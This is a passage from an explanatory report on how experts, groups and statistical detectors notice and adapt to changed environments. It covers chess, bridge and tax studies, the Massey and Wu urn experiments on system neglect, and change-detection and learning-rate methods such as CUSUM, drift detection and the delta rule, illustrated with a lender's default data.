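Their second experiment used ordinary tactical positions and gave another 36 experts five minutes to find the best move in each. In four of the positions, a familiar move seemed to lead to an advantage and a less obvious one to a bigger advantage. In one of these four, the familiar move lost the game. International masters and grandmasters, taken together, found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. In the position where the familiar move lost, the top group found the best move only 75% of the time and candidate masters 13%. In a fifth, easier position, all the experts avoided the trap.

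The stronger players were more likely to see the best move at once, which the top group did half the time and candidate masters did 9% of the time. They were also more likely to find it later if they missed it at first. On the three positions where this comparison was possible, the top group did so in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 11 of 32 for candidate masters.

The third experiment came closer to a change of regime. Bilalić and colleagues recruited 12 specialists in one line of play and showed them three positions in turn. In the first, a standard plan works. In the second, the position of one bishop spoils the plan. In the third, the bishop is still there, but other differences make the plan work again. All 12 players solved the first two. Four of the five grandmasters solved the third, but none of the other seven players did. Most players thought of the right plan and rejected it, apparently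 because the bishop had just been a good reason to reject it.

From these results, Bilalić and colleagues conclude that greater expertise makes people less inflexible. The pattern across skill levels is clear, but it does not show that further practice would make a given candidate master more flexible, because players who were flexible to begin with may be the ones who become grandmasters. The researchers think the strongest players find the rarer solution because they have met it often enough to recall it quickly. That kind of flexibility helps when the right answer to a new situation is already in the expert's memory, but it would help much less in conditions that nobody has seen before.

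### When the rules themselves change

Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg altered the rules of bridge, then had experts and novices play against a computer. Later writers often cite the result as proof that rule changes hurt experts more than novices, but they disagree about which changes did so. The philosopher Daniel Kilov (2020), in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, writes that experts generally suffered more from any rule change. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, mentions only a version with a new bidding procedure. Bilalić and colleagues report that experts had more trouble than novices with deep changes to the game's structure, but less trouble with changes to its appearance.

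That last account is the most specific, and it makes sense if practised players respond to the structure of a hand while beginners respond to how things look. The safer conclusion is that experts are vulnerable to changes in the relationships their habits depend on, not that every new rule sets them back more than it does beginners.

Bilalić and colleagues add that the experts still played the altered game better than the novices. Suppose an expert makes the right play 90% of the time and a novice 50%, and a rule change lowers these figures to 70% and 45%. The expert has lost 20 points and the novice only 5, partly because the novice had less skill to lose, but the expert is still the better choice of partner for the next game. Suppose also that the expert is back at 90% after ten games, while the novice takes thirty to get back to 50%. The expert then has the larger drop but performs better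 throughout and recovers faster. A report of the drop alone would leave out both of these advantages, and a single comparison made straight after the change would leave out the faster recovery.

Tax law is a more realistic case than bridge with altered rules, because it does change and practitioners have to keep up. Wiley and Kilov both cite a 1991 experiment as showing that expert accountants were worse than novices at applying a new tax law, which Kilov describes as making an earlier rule about deductions obsolete. But Marchant, Robinson and colleagues, who reported the experiment in *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning* (1991), set out to study whether people could apply the reasoning from a decided tax case to a new problem. They compared students on an introductory tax course with experienced practitioners from multinational accounting firms.

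In the first experiment, participants read a decided case and then tackled the problem. Students and experts both carried over a little of the reasoning, and experience made no difference to how much. In the next two experiments, Marchant and colleagues tried to help participants by having them work through the case in a way that suited the problem and by supplying several cases. This helped the students but, to the researchers' surprise, made the experts do worse. The researchers traced the harm to the more experienced practitioners, for whom the help had brought to mind a highly practised rule that got in the way. The less experienced practitioners responded as expected.

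So the experts were at no special disadvantage until something reminded them of the old rule. This is narrower than a general inability to accept new law, but the problem may still be common in practice, since a new tax law will often remind practitioners of the rule it replaces.

The tax study also seems to contradict the chess study, because its most experienced participants were the most rigid. The findings may differ because the studies measured different things. A chess rating reflects results against other players, so a grandmaster must be exceptionally good. Marchant and colleagues grouped practitioners by experience, and someone can spend many years in a job without getting much better at it. This would fit Ericsson's view that rigidity comes from letting a skill become automatic, though neither study was designed to test that.

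### When the better option becomes the worse one

Experiments on repeated choice involve minutes of practice instead of years, but they record every decision before and after a change. In Lejarraga, Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2014), *Decisions from Experience*, 20 individuals and 20 groups of three played six games of 100 choices between two buttons, each with some chance of winning or losing points. In one game, the first button won 10 points 90% of the time and otherwise lost 20. After 20 choices, its chance of winning fell by one percentage point per choice until it reached 50%. The second button offered the same amounts with a steady 70% chance of winning. The first button was therefore better for the first 40 choices and worse for the rest. Participants saw the results of both buttons after every choice. They knew that the chances might change, but not whether or when they would.

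Across the six games, groups chose the better button 77% of the time before the reversal and 45% of the time after it. Individuals went from 69% to 53%. Groups look far less adaptable when measured by the drop from baseline, which was 32 percentage points for groups and 16 for individuals.

But the button that was right before the reversal was wrong after it. Groups pressed that button 77% of the time before the reversal and 55% after, and individuals 69% and 47%, so both moved away from it by about 22 points. If neither had moved at all, groups would have been right 23% of the time after the reversal and individuals 31%. The individuals' lead of 8 points after the reversal is the same size as their shortfall before it, so they need not have been any better at adapting. They had less to change because they had never settled on the first button as firmly.

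Lejarraga and colleagues found that the individuals did switch between buttons more often than the groups, on 26% of choices against 19%, but they doubt that weaker commitment is the main explanation and instead favour differences in memory. The groups' choices were closer than the individuals' to those of a formula that averages every result so far. The best-fitting version of a memory model also had a slower rate of forgetting for groups than for individuals. The researchers considered whether majority or unanimous voting had slowed the groups, but simulated groups that voted in these ways mostly adapted sooner than the real ones.

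Memory and commitment may be linked. A group that remembers more early results has good reason to feel surer of its first choice, but those same results later make it slower to adapt. In an earlier experiment by Tim Rakow and Kevin Miler, which Lejarraga and colleagues describe, people who could consult summaries of past results also chose better while the odds were steady and, in most cases, adapted less well once the odds changed. Adapting slowly after a long stable period can even be rational if changes are rare enough. These findings don't show how long recovery takes, because the percentages are averages over the whole period after the reversal.

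People may also find some changes harder to follow than others. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez, 2022), 525 people recruited online chose 100 times between a safe button that always gave 250 points and a risky one that gave 500 or nothing. The chance of winning 500 rose steadily from 1% to 100% for some participants and fell from 100% to almost zero for others. The odds changed from the first choice, so there was no stable phase, but in both groups one button was better for the first half and the other for the second.

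Participants chose correctly more often when the risky button got worse than when it improved. Among those who saw the results of both buttons, 64% of choices in the second half were right when the risky button had got worse and 52% when it had improved. Among those who saw only the result of the button they pressed, the figures were 67% and 44%. When the risky button improved, participants did not choose it more than half the time until after choice 75, although it had been the better one since choice 51.

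One reason could be that people disappointed by an option early on stop trying it and never learn that it has improved. Konstantinidis and colleagues argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, because the difference persisted among people who saw the results of both options. They call the effect of direction robust.

A general preference for the safe button could account for much of it, though. A third set of participants played with the risky button fixed at 50%, so that the two buttons were worth the same on average. They chose the risky button 44% of the time if they saw both results and 38% if they saw only their own. A preference of that strength alone would produce gaps of roughly 12 and 24 points between the two directions, and Konstantinidis and colleagues observed gaps of 12 and 23. In Rakow and Miler's games, where both buttons were risky, the evidence for a direction effect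 was inconclusive. So it is unclear whether people are slower to notice improvement or just less inclined to gamble on it.

### Whether expertise is brittle

Kilov draws on many studies of experts to argue that expertise is brittle. He means that it seldom carries over to similar tasks, that it often fails when something changes within the expert's own field, and that experts can miss a new solution even when nothing has changed. He says expertise can be more or less brittle, and accepts that some skills, such as reading, work almost anywhere.

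He gives several examples of skills that transferred poorly. Surgeons' years of practice and number of keyhole operations were unrelated to how well they did on a virtual-reality simulator of those operations. Air-traffic controllers, who track many aircraft at once, were no better than anyone else at memory tasks with shapes and colours. Professional baseball players who routinely hit balls travelling at over 153 km/h could not hit the softball champion Jennie Finch's pitches at 110 km/h.

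He suggests, "more speculatively", that experts may become brittle for the same reason as software. A component of a program may accept only a certain range of inputs. If the inputs change, its errors spread through everything that depends on it, and programmers may be unable to replace it because they have built too much on top. If expert skills also rest on simpler ones, an expert may find a basic habit harder to change than a novice would. Kilov offers this only as a possibility and says that he is agnostic about what explains the findings. (A similar habit appeared in the language agents that kept to a recorded action after their task had changed.)

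The transfer studies show that expertise is narrow, which is a less serious problem than being brittle. The air-traffic controllers did no better and no worse than other people on the unfamiliar task. The lender's algorithm, by contrast, did worse after the change than it would have if it had never been given the employer cue. To show similar harm in people, researchers have to find experts doing worse than comparable people without the experience. The tax study comes closest. In the most popular example, Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the water surface in a tilted container. That result is less secure, because Bilalić and colleagues note that a more controlled replication found the opposite.

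Kilov concedes that the rule changes in the bridge study were arbitrary. Real changes usually have causes that an expert may understand. A lender who knows why the government has capped interest rates can work out which borrowers other banks will turn away, which a novice probably cannot do. But real changes often come without warning, whereas an experimenter announces new rules before the game, so the bridge study could also make adaptation look easier than it is.

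The chess results are hard to reconcile with a simple trade-off between skill and flexibility. Bilalić and colleagues found that experts missed better moves in favour of a familiar solution. They used no warm-up problems, so the habit came from the players' whole careers, which makes the results better evidence of what long practice does. Kilov describes the experts as first solving four warm-up problems with the same solution, but that was the design of an earlier study by Pertti Saariluoma. Candidate masters fell for the familiar solution most often and grandmasters least often. If elaborate skills became rigid as elaborate software does, grandmasters should have fallen for it most. Bilalić and colleagues think that the best players' knowledge is more finely divided, so a small difference on the board can bring a different move to mind. This leaves open whether varied practice can give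 ordinary experts the same ability.

None of the chess, bridge or tax studies randomly assigned people to long or short practice. Bilalić and colleagues cite James Reason's work on disasters in which experienced nuclear power-station controllers stuck to a practised routine after a malfunction had made it wrong. But beginners don't run such control rooms, so we can't tell from these accidents whether someone with less practice would have done better.

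## Noticing that the environment has changed

The power-station controllers who stuck to a practised routine may have been unable to give it up, or they may not have realised that the malfunction had made it wrong. A better alarm would help only in the second case. To study noticing separately, researchers need a task where nobody has old habits to unlearn and where they can calculate the right answer at every step. Massey and Wu (2005) designed such a task, using coloured balls, in *Detecting Regime Shifts*.

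### Two urns and one possible switch

In each round, a computer draws ten balls, one at a time. It starts with a red urn, which holds mostly red balls and some blue ones, and may switch to a blue urn, which has the proportions reversed. Before each draw, including the first, there is a fixed probability q that it switches, and after switching it stays with the blue urn for the rest of the round. Participants see the balls but not the urn, and after each ball they state the probability that the switch has happened. The change rate q and the contents of both urns stay on the screen throughout.

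The contents of the urns determine how noisy the signals are. If the blue urn is 60% blue and the red urn is 40% blue, a blue ball is 1.5 times as likely to be drawn from the blue urn as from the red urn. With 90% and 10%, it is 9 times as likely. This ratio is d.

Suppose the first two balls are blue. The computer may have switched before the first ball, between the two, or not at all. For each case, the table shows how many rounds out of 10,000 would produce two blue balls, where b is the share of blue balls in the blue urn.

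| History | Probability | Noisy and stable (d = 1.5, q = 0.05) | Clear and unstable (d = 9, q = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch before the first ball | q × b² | 180 | 1,620 |
| Switch between the balls | (1 − q)q × (1 − b)b | 114 | 144 |
| No switch | (1 − q)² × (1 − b)² | 1,444 | 64 |

In the noisy, stable system, 294 of the 1,738 rounds that begin with two blue balls include a switch, so the right answer is 17%. In the clear, unstable system, 1,764 of 1,828 do, so the right answer is 96.5%. A later paper, *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025), gives 92% for the clear, unstable system, but that is the answer for a change rate of 0.10.

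Longer sequences need only one line of arithmetic per ball. Let O be the current odds that the switch has happened, starting at 0. Then

new odds = (O + q)/(1 − q) × d after a blue ball, or (O + q)/(1 − q) ÷ d after a red one.

The fraction allows for a switch just before the draw, and Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by d if the ball is blue or divides them by d if it is red. In the noisy system, two blue balls raise the odds of a switch from 0 to 0.079 and then to 0.204, which is again a probability of 17%. In the clear system, they raise the odds to 2.25 and then to 27.6, a probability of 96.5%. A red ball on the third draw would lower the probability to 15% in the noisy system and 79% in the clear one.

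### Attending to the balls and neglecting the urns

How strongly two blue balls indicate a change depends on the system that produced them. With d = 1.5, the correct probability that a change has occurred is 17% if the change rate is 0.05 and 52% if it is 0.20. With d = 9, the probabilities at the same two rates are 83% and 96.5%. Someone who always answered 60% would overreact by 43 points in the first system and underreact by more than 36 in the last.

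Massey and Wu predicted that people would make a milder version of this mistake, which they called system neglect. People would focus mainly on the latest signals and give too little weight to how reliable those signals are and how often the environment changes. They would therefore be most likely to overreact when the environment is stable and the signals are noisy, and most likely to underreact when the environment is unstable and the signals are clear. Because the prediction is about how reactions differ between environments, it would still hold if people underreacted everywhere, provided they did so most in unstable environments with clear signals.

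The idea comes from work by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky on judgements about an unchanging world. If a coin is biased 70% towards either heads or tails, people find 4 heads in 5 tosses more convincing evidence of a bias towards heads than 32 in 60, because 80% looks more extreme than 53%. But with such a coin, only the surplus of heads over tails matters. A surplus of 3, as in the first case, makes a bias towards heads 93% likely, while a surplus of 4, as in the second, makes it 97% likely.

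Massey and Wu first tested 40 people at the University of Chicago on 12 systems, each pairing a ratio of 1.5, 3 or 9 with a change rate of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20. They compared how far each blue ball moved a participant's estimate with how far Bayes' rule would have moved it from the same starting point. In the clearest and least stable system, the typical movement was 11.6 percentage points when it should have been 23.1. In the noisiest and most stable system, it was 2.2 points when it should have been 5.6.

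These raw figures support the hypothesis only weakly. The shortfall in points was larger in the clear, unstable system, as predicted, but participants moved about half as far as they should have in that system and proportionally even less at the other extreme. They underreacted in 11 of the 12 systems. When Massey and Wu compared the systems in pairs, 37 of the 48 comparisons matched the prediction.

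The second study gives better evidence. Answers contain random error, and if the right answer is close to 100%, most errors will fall below it and look like underreaction. Massey and Wu therefore chose sequences of six balls that had nearly the same right answer in different systems. For example, the right answer is 41% both for three reds followed by three blues when d is 1.5 and q is 0.05, and for red, red, blue, red, blue, red when d is 4 and q is 0.15. If random error were the only cause, estimates would be equally high in both cases. The 32 participants generally gave higher estimates when the balls suggested a change but the system did not, and 23 of 27 comparisons between systems went in the predicted direction.

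In the third study, 50 students earned nine cents each time they correctly predicted the colour of the next ball. On average, they first predicted blue when the probability of a switch had reached 90% in the clearest and least stable system, but only 11% in the noisiest and most stable one. These thresholds probably exaggerate the effect. In the clear system, a single blue ball raises the probability from almost nothing to about 70%, so even a perfect forecaster would never start predicting blue at 50%. In the noisy system, anyone who guessed blue on a whim would lower the average.

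Participants in this study changed their predictions on 16.1% of draws, compared with 11.3% for Bayes' rule, so overall they overreacted, whereas participants in the first study had underreacted. Massey and Wu suggest that people who report a probability can make small, cautious adjustments, which a choice between red and blue does not allow. The overall level of reaction therefore seems to depend on how the experimenter asks the question, while the difference between systems appears either way. (Others have found a similar pattern in people who forecast demand from time series.)

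### Why experience taught so little

The first study gave participants a new system after every ten balls, so they may never have had time to get used to one. Li and colleagues instead assigned each of 240 students to one of the same 12 systems for 20 rounds. After each round, the computer showed them which urn every ball had come from and how much they had earned.

The students earned $11.05 on average. Someone using Bayes' rule would have earned $12.95, and someone who always answered 50% would have earned $8.00, so the students achieved about three fifths of the possible gain over always answering 50%. This time they overreacted outright in the noisiest, most stable systems. Of the 48 comparisons, 43 were in the direction system neglect predicts, and 40 still were in the last four rounds.

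With experience, students' earnings, measured against Bayes' rule, improved reliably in three systems, all with a ratio of 9. Across all systems, though, only 131 of the 240 students improved at all, about as many as would by chance.

To explain the difference, Li and colleagues modelled each student as following a simple rule, adding a fixed amount to the estimate after a blue ball and making another fixed adjustment after a red one. The version closest to Bayes' rule adds 5 points per blue ball in the noisiest, most stable system and 58 points in the clearest, least stable one. Students had to learn the right amounts from feedback, and a round can mislead them even when the feedback is accurate.

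In one round with a ratio of 3 and a change rate of 0.10, the computer switched urns before the second ball, which happened to be red, and the next five balls were blue. In hindsight, the most profitable rule for this round was to raise the estimate by 38 points after a blue ball and by 20 points even after a red one. On other rounds from the same system, that rule's results ranged from a 64-cent loss to a 77-cent gain. The best rule for one round with a ratio of 9 and a change rate of 0.02 earned between 48 and 80 cents on every other round from its system.

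People learned more in systems where what they learned in one round also applied to the others. Li and colleagues could not fully separate this from the systems' overall profitability, because the two were closely correlated. They suggest that giving feedback on several rounds at once might work better, since chance effects in individual rounds would partly cancel out.

This was a kind environment by Hogarth's definition, because the students learned and were paid in the same system. Their feedback was also immediate and unambiguous, which Li and colleagues point out is rare outside the laboratory. A loan officer who learns a year after lending that one borrower has defaulted has much less information.

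### Is it really neglect?

Wang, Wu and Wu (2026), in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, repeated the task with 30 people in a brain scanner. They fitted a version of Bayes' rule in which a person can act as if q and d differed from their true values. On average, participants treated change rates of 0.01 and 0.10 as 0.037 and 0.065, so a tenfold difference shrank to less than a twofold one. They treated ratios of 1.5 and 9 as about 2 and 3.5.

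One reviewer, whose comments eLife published with the paper by Wang and colleagues, pointed out another possible explanation for these numbers. The change rates in the experiment were 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, which average about 0.05. Participants might have attended well to each rate but pulled it towards the average of those they had met. This would raise 0.01, lower 0.10 and leave 0.05 nearly unchanged, which matches the results. The reviewer also suggested that some people ignore the numbers altogether, or that they shade their answers towards 50%.

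Wang and colleagues replied that the 2005 paper had already dealt with such possibilities by checking median answers and matching sequences. The matched sequences are evidence against a bias towards 50%, because the right answers were all close to 50%. But they don't rule out a pull towards the average rate of change. Even with matched sequences, someone who treated every change rate as middling would overestimate the chance of a switch in stable systems and underestimate it in unstable ones.

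The 2025 experiment is a better reply because each student saw only one system, so no average across systems could pull the estimates towards it. The pattern still appeared, though it was somewhat weaker than in the 2005 study, which may mean that the pull towards the average accounts for part of the earlier effect. Students could also have arrived with an idea of a normal rate of change. In practice, that would be hard to tell apart from neglect, and it would lead to the same mistakes.

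Wang and colleagues found no correlation between how a person weighted the change rate and how the same person weighted the ratio. This suggests that participants differed in more than just how much attention they paid to the numbers on the screen, although 30 people are too few to be sure.

### A running total of surprises

Engineers who monitor factories and programmers who monitor prediction models have the same problem of telling a change from a run of bad luck. One of their standard tools is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, credits to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. It first expresses each new observation x as a number of standard deviations above the usual average:

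y = (x − usual average)/standard deviation

It then updates a running total C, which starts at 0:

new C = the larger of 0 and (C + y − k)

The program raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. A second total detects falls in the same way. Subtracting k makes the total drift back towards zero while nothing has changed. Without the floor at zero, the total could become very negative during a long quiet period, and a later rise would take longer to trigger the alarm. Users usually set k to half the change they want to detect, so k is ½ for a change of one standard deviation.

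The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives a simulated example whose figures could represent a lender's monthly defaults per thousand loans. The average is usually 50, with a standard deviation of 5, but from month 8 the true average is about 56.5.

| Month | Defaults | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
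| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

With h = 5, the alarm comes in month 12, the fifth month of the new regime. With h = 4, it would have come in month 10, and with h = 2, in month 4, before anything had changed. None of the monthly figures is extreme enough to stand out by itself, and the highest, 60.7, comes from the old regime.

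The running total also yields a rough estimate of the new average, 55.2. This is too low because it averages every month since the total last left zero, which was month 2, and so includes six months from before the change. (How far to revise an estimate after a surprise is a separate problem from noticing the change.)

CUSUM is closely related to the arithmetic for the urns. With normally distributed noise and k = ½, y − k is the logarithm of how much likelier the observation is if the average has risen by one standard deviation than if it hasn't changed. CUSUM adds these logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the likelihood ratios, as Bayes' rule does. For coloured balls, it would add log d after a blue ball and subtract log d after a red one. With h = 5, an alarm would take 13 blue balls in a row if d is 1.5, but only 3 if d is 9.

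But the formula doesn't include how often changes occur, so whoever chooses the limit h has to set it high where changes are rare and lower where they are frequent.

### False alarms and delay

The table shows the average number of observations before an alarm. The first row gives the wait for a false alarm, and the other rows give the delay after a real change. The last column is for a simpler rule that raises an alarm at any single value more than three standard deviations from the average. The figures for the smallest change come from the software company JMP, and the rest are from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

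| Change in the average (standard deviations) | CUSUM (k = ½, h = 5) | Single-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 465 | 370 |
| 0.25 | 139 | 281 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

CUSUM detects the one-standard-deviation change it is designed for much faster than the single-value rule does, and it gives fewer false alarms. The single-value rule is faster for very large changes, so engineers often run the two together. According to Bourazas, CUSUM has optimality properties for a change of a given size, but these are of limited use to someone who doesn't know how large the change will be. A change a quarter of the expected size takes 139 observations to detect, or more than eleven years of monthly figures.

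A lower limit shortens these delays but makes false alarms more frequent, as SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM* notes in comparing limits of 4 and 5. At a rate of one false alarm in 465 observations, a bank that monitors 100 series will get a false alarm about every five observation periods. If staff learn to ignore the alarms, detecting changes quickly is of little use.

Outside knowledge can sometimes speed up detection without adding many false alarms. After a repair, for example, an engineer has reason to suspect that the fault is still there. Starting the total at h/2, half the alarm threshold, instead of zero cuts the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation change from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the average wait for a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430. The gain depends on the fault being present at the restart, because otherwise the extra amount soon disappears from the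 total.

Methods for detecting change often monitor a prediction program's mistakes. The drift detection method tracks the error rate p over the n cases since it last declared a change, along with its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest. When p + s rises above the stored p plus two stored standard errors, the method issues a warning, and the program starts saving cases for retraining. At three stored standard errors, the method declares a change.

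The lender's formula that relied on the employer cue was wrong 5% of the time before the employer got into trouble and 50% of the time afterwards. If errors arrive at exactly those rates, the drift detection method needs about 30 applications to detect the change if the formula had handled 1,000 beforehand, and almost 100 if it had handled 10,000. The longer record makes the old error rate more certain, but it also dilutes the new errors. The groups in Lejarraga and colleagues' experiment, whose choices resembled an average of every result so far, were also slow to adapt.

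ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, discards old results when the environment seems to have changed. It keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the environment is stable and shrinks after a change. The user no longer has to choose a window length, but still has to decide how large a difference counts as more than chance. Requiring a larger difference reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes.

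### Outcomes that arrive late or never

All these delays are measured in outcomes, so the wait for those outcomes has to be added. If the lender learns each month's results a year late, and a change takes ten monthly figures to detect, she will lend by the old rule for 22 months before she detects it. Lowering the limit barely helps, because it can shorten only the ten months.

Late outcomes can also arrive in a misleading order. A loan can default in its third month, but it counts as repaid only at the end of its term. Defaults are therefore overrepresented among recent loans with known outcomes, and a detector that used only those loans would raise an alarm when nothing had changed. Lenders can avoid this problem by comparing loans at the same age, for example by the share in default after six months, but they still have to wait six months.

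Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether the applicants a lender refuses would have repaid. If those applicants become safer, a detector that depends on outcomes won't pick up the change. The lender could accept a small random sample of the people she would normally refuse, but that costs money and is slow. If she accepts 1% of them, she needs about a thousand such applicants to observe ten outcomes.

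She could also monitor the applications, which she can see immediately. This would detect a change in P(x), whether or not the change makes the formula less accurate, but would usually miss a change in P(y|x). Tracking an early sign of default, such as a missed first payment, is a reasonable compromise, as long as missed payments keep their usual relation to default.

### How a detector can make the same mistakes

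The user of CUSUM has to supply the usual average, the standard deviation, the size of change to look for and the limit at which it signals a change. If the standard deviation is wrong, CUSUM will produce errors much like those people made in the urn experiments.

Suppose someone sets the detector for a standard deviation of 5 and uses it everywhere. Where the true standard deviation is 7.5, a standard approximation suggests that false alarms will come about every 36 observations instead of every 465. Where it is 2.5, the detector will take about 125 observations to detect a rise of one true standard deviation, while a correctly set detector would take about 10. Using the same settings everywhere therefore leads to overreaction in noisy environments and underreaction where signals are clear, a pattern called system neglect. Using one limit regardless of how often each environment changes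 would likewise lead to overreaction where changes are rare and underreaction where they are frequent.

The errors have different causes, however. Participants in the urn experiments had the correct figures in front of them but made too little use of them. A detector applies its settings consistently, so correcting the settings corrects its errors, whereas most of the students' errors remained after 20 rounds of accurate feedback. The detector therefore has the advantage when someone knows the right settings.

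Massey and Wu acknowledge that decision makers usually don't know the probability of a change (q) or how diagnostic the signals are (d). In their experiments, Bayes' rule used the true values of both, so the 15% shortfall in students' earnings in 2025 is relative to a perfectly informed algorithm. A real detector has to estimate q and d, and would do worse than that benchmark by an amount these experiments did not measure.

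Some settings are also easier to estimate than others. A few years of stable monthly figures give a usable average and standard deviation, but the change rate can be estimated only from past changes. A lender whose records contain a single recession has very little basis for estimating how often future recessions will occur.

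## How much to learn from each surprise

A lender who suspects a change still has to decide what to expect next month. If she ignores a bad result, she may go on lending by an outdated figure, and if she takes every bad result as the new normal, she will chase noise. The simplest formula for this decision is the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (latest outcome − old estimate)

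A forecaster with a learning rate of 0 ignores the latest outcome, while at a rate of 1 she takes it as her new estimate. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2013) illustrates the delta rule with a fictional share whose daily price varies around an average of $10, with a noise variance of 1, until the average jumps to $20.

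After the jump, each new price reduces the expected error by a fraction equal to the learning rate, α. At a rate of 0.2, the expected error after n prices is 10 × 0.8ⁿ, which first falls below 1 after 11 prices. At 0.8, it is 10 × 0.2ⁿ, which falls below 1 after two. But the higher rate also makes the estimate follow the noise more closely. In a long stable period, the variance of the estimate settles at α/(2 − α) times the noise variance, which is about 0.11 times at a rate of 0.2 and 0.67 times at 0.8.

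The better rate has the lower total squared error. Each $10 jump in the average adds about 174 more to the slow rule's total than to the fast rule's, but the fast rule's total grows by an extra 0.56 with every price. The slow rule is therefore better only if the average stays the same for more than about 312 prices between jumps. If the jumps are $2 instead of $10, that threshold falls to 12 prices.

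Wilson and colleagues found that the best fixed learning rate usually rises as changes become more frequent, but only up to a point. If nearly every outcome comes from a new regime, the latest one is almost no help in predicting the next, so the best forecast is the long-run average and the best learning rate falls to near zero.

### Rates that adjust

In the share example, the ideal rate is high just after the jump and low the rest of the time. If the average never changed, the learner should average all the prices so far, using a rate of 1/n for the nth price. Such a learner responds less and less to new prices, which is a problem if the average can change.

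The Kalman gain, named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman, suits an average that drifts by a small random amount at every step. Let P be the variance of the learner's uncertainty about the current average, and R the noise variance. Then

Kalman gain = P/(P + R)

The learner uses this gain as the learning rate. Each price reduces the uncertainty to (1 − gain) × P, and the drift increases it again before the next price. Suppose that R is 1, the drift has a variance of 0.05 per step, and the learner starts with almost no knowledge (P = 100). The first four rates are 0.99, 0.51, 0.36 and 0.29, and the rate settles at 0.20. With a drift variance of 3.2, it would settle at 0.80. So each of the two fixed rates is right in the long run for some speed of drift. The gain doesn't depend on the size of the latest error.

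It makes a great deal of difference when the average jumps. A common rule for that case is

α = Ω + τ(1 − Ω)

Here Ω is the probability, given the latest price, that the average changed just before that price. τ is the share of the learner's uncertainty about the next price that comes from not knowing the average rather than from noise. It equals P/(P + R), the same formula as the Kalman gain. The rate is τ if a change is impossible and 1 if a change is certain, in which case the learner discards the old estimate.

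In this example, the learner has seen 19 prices averaging $10, so τ is 0.05. The change rate is also 0.05, and a new average could lie anywhere between $0 and $30. The table shows how the learner should react to different prices on the next day.

| Next price | Ω | Learning rate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 | 0.01 | 0.06 | $10.06 |
| $12 | 0.03 | 0.08 | $10.16 |
| $13 | 0.24 | 0.28 | $10.85 |
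| $14 | 0.90 | 0.91 | $13.62 |
| $20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | $20.00 |

A price of $12 hardly moves the estimate, but a price of $14 almost replaces it. After a jump to $20, the learner has only one price from the new regime, so τ rises to one half. The next learning rates are roughly ½, ⅓ and ¼, so the estimate is close to an average of only the new prices.

The rule depends heavily on knowing the noise. If the standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the correct rate for a price of $14 would be 0.10 instead of 0.91.

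### Choosing a retraining window

A bank that retrains its formula on the last k months of data makes the same decision when it chooses k. An average of the last nine prices has the same steady variance as the delta rule at a rate of 0.2, and the prices behind the two estimates are equally old on average. But the window gives nine prices equal weight and drops the rest, while the delta rule gradually reduces the weight of older prices. After the jump from $10 to $20, the window's expected error falls below $1 after nine prices, compared with 11 for the delta rule.

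*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) splits the error of a model trained on a window of recent data into two parts. Statistical error comes from having too few cases, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of cases. Drift error comes from cases that no longer resemble the present, and grows as the window reaches further back. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) finds that if the environment moves by at most Δ per period, the best window length is proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the resulting error is proportional to Δ^(1/3). So if drift becomes eight times as fast, the bank should cut its window to a quarter of the length, and its error will still double.

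*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) reports tests of a program that looks for anomalies in a stream of data, using windows of 100 to 2,000 cases. Window size made little difference before the environment changed, mainly because the researchers had trained the model in advance. After the change, the model with the longest window adapted more slowly than the one with the shortest, but ended up more accurate. A window of 1,000 came second, clearly behind 2,000 but with a considerably shorter delay. The researchers eventually used a group of models with windows of 1,000 to 3,000 cases.

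*A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) offers a way for the bank to choose a window without knowing how fast its environment is drifting. To decide whether 12 months is too long, the program compares the model trained on all 12 with models trained on only the last month, the last two months and so on. Each comparison tests both models on the months used to train the shorter one. If the 12-month model does worse in any comparison by more than chance would allow, the program rejects that window. It then uses the longest window that passes. ADWIN also shortens its window when old and new results differ, but this method tests whether the old data make predictions worse, so a change that doesn't harm predictions need not shorten the window.

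*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* proves that its method's error stays within a constant factor of what the best window of recent data could guarantee, whether or not the data are drifting. But even the best window can still give a large error if the environment has just changed abruptly and few new cases exist.

### Running several learners at once

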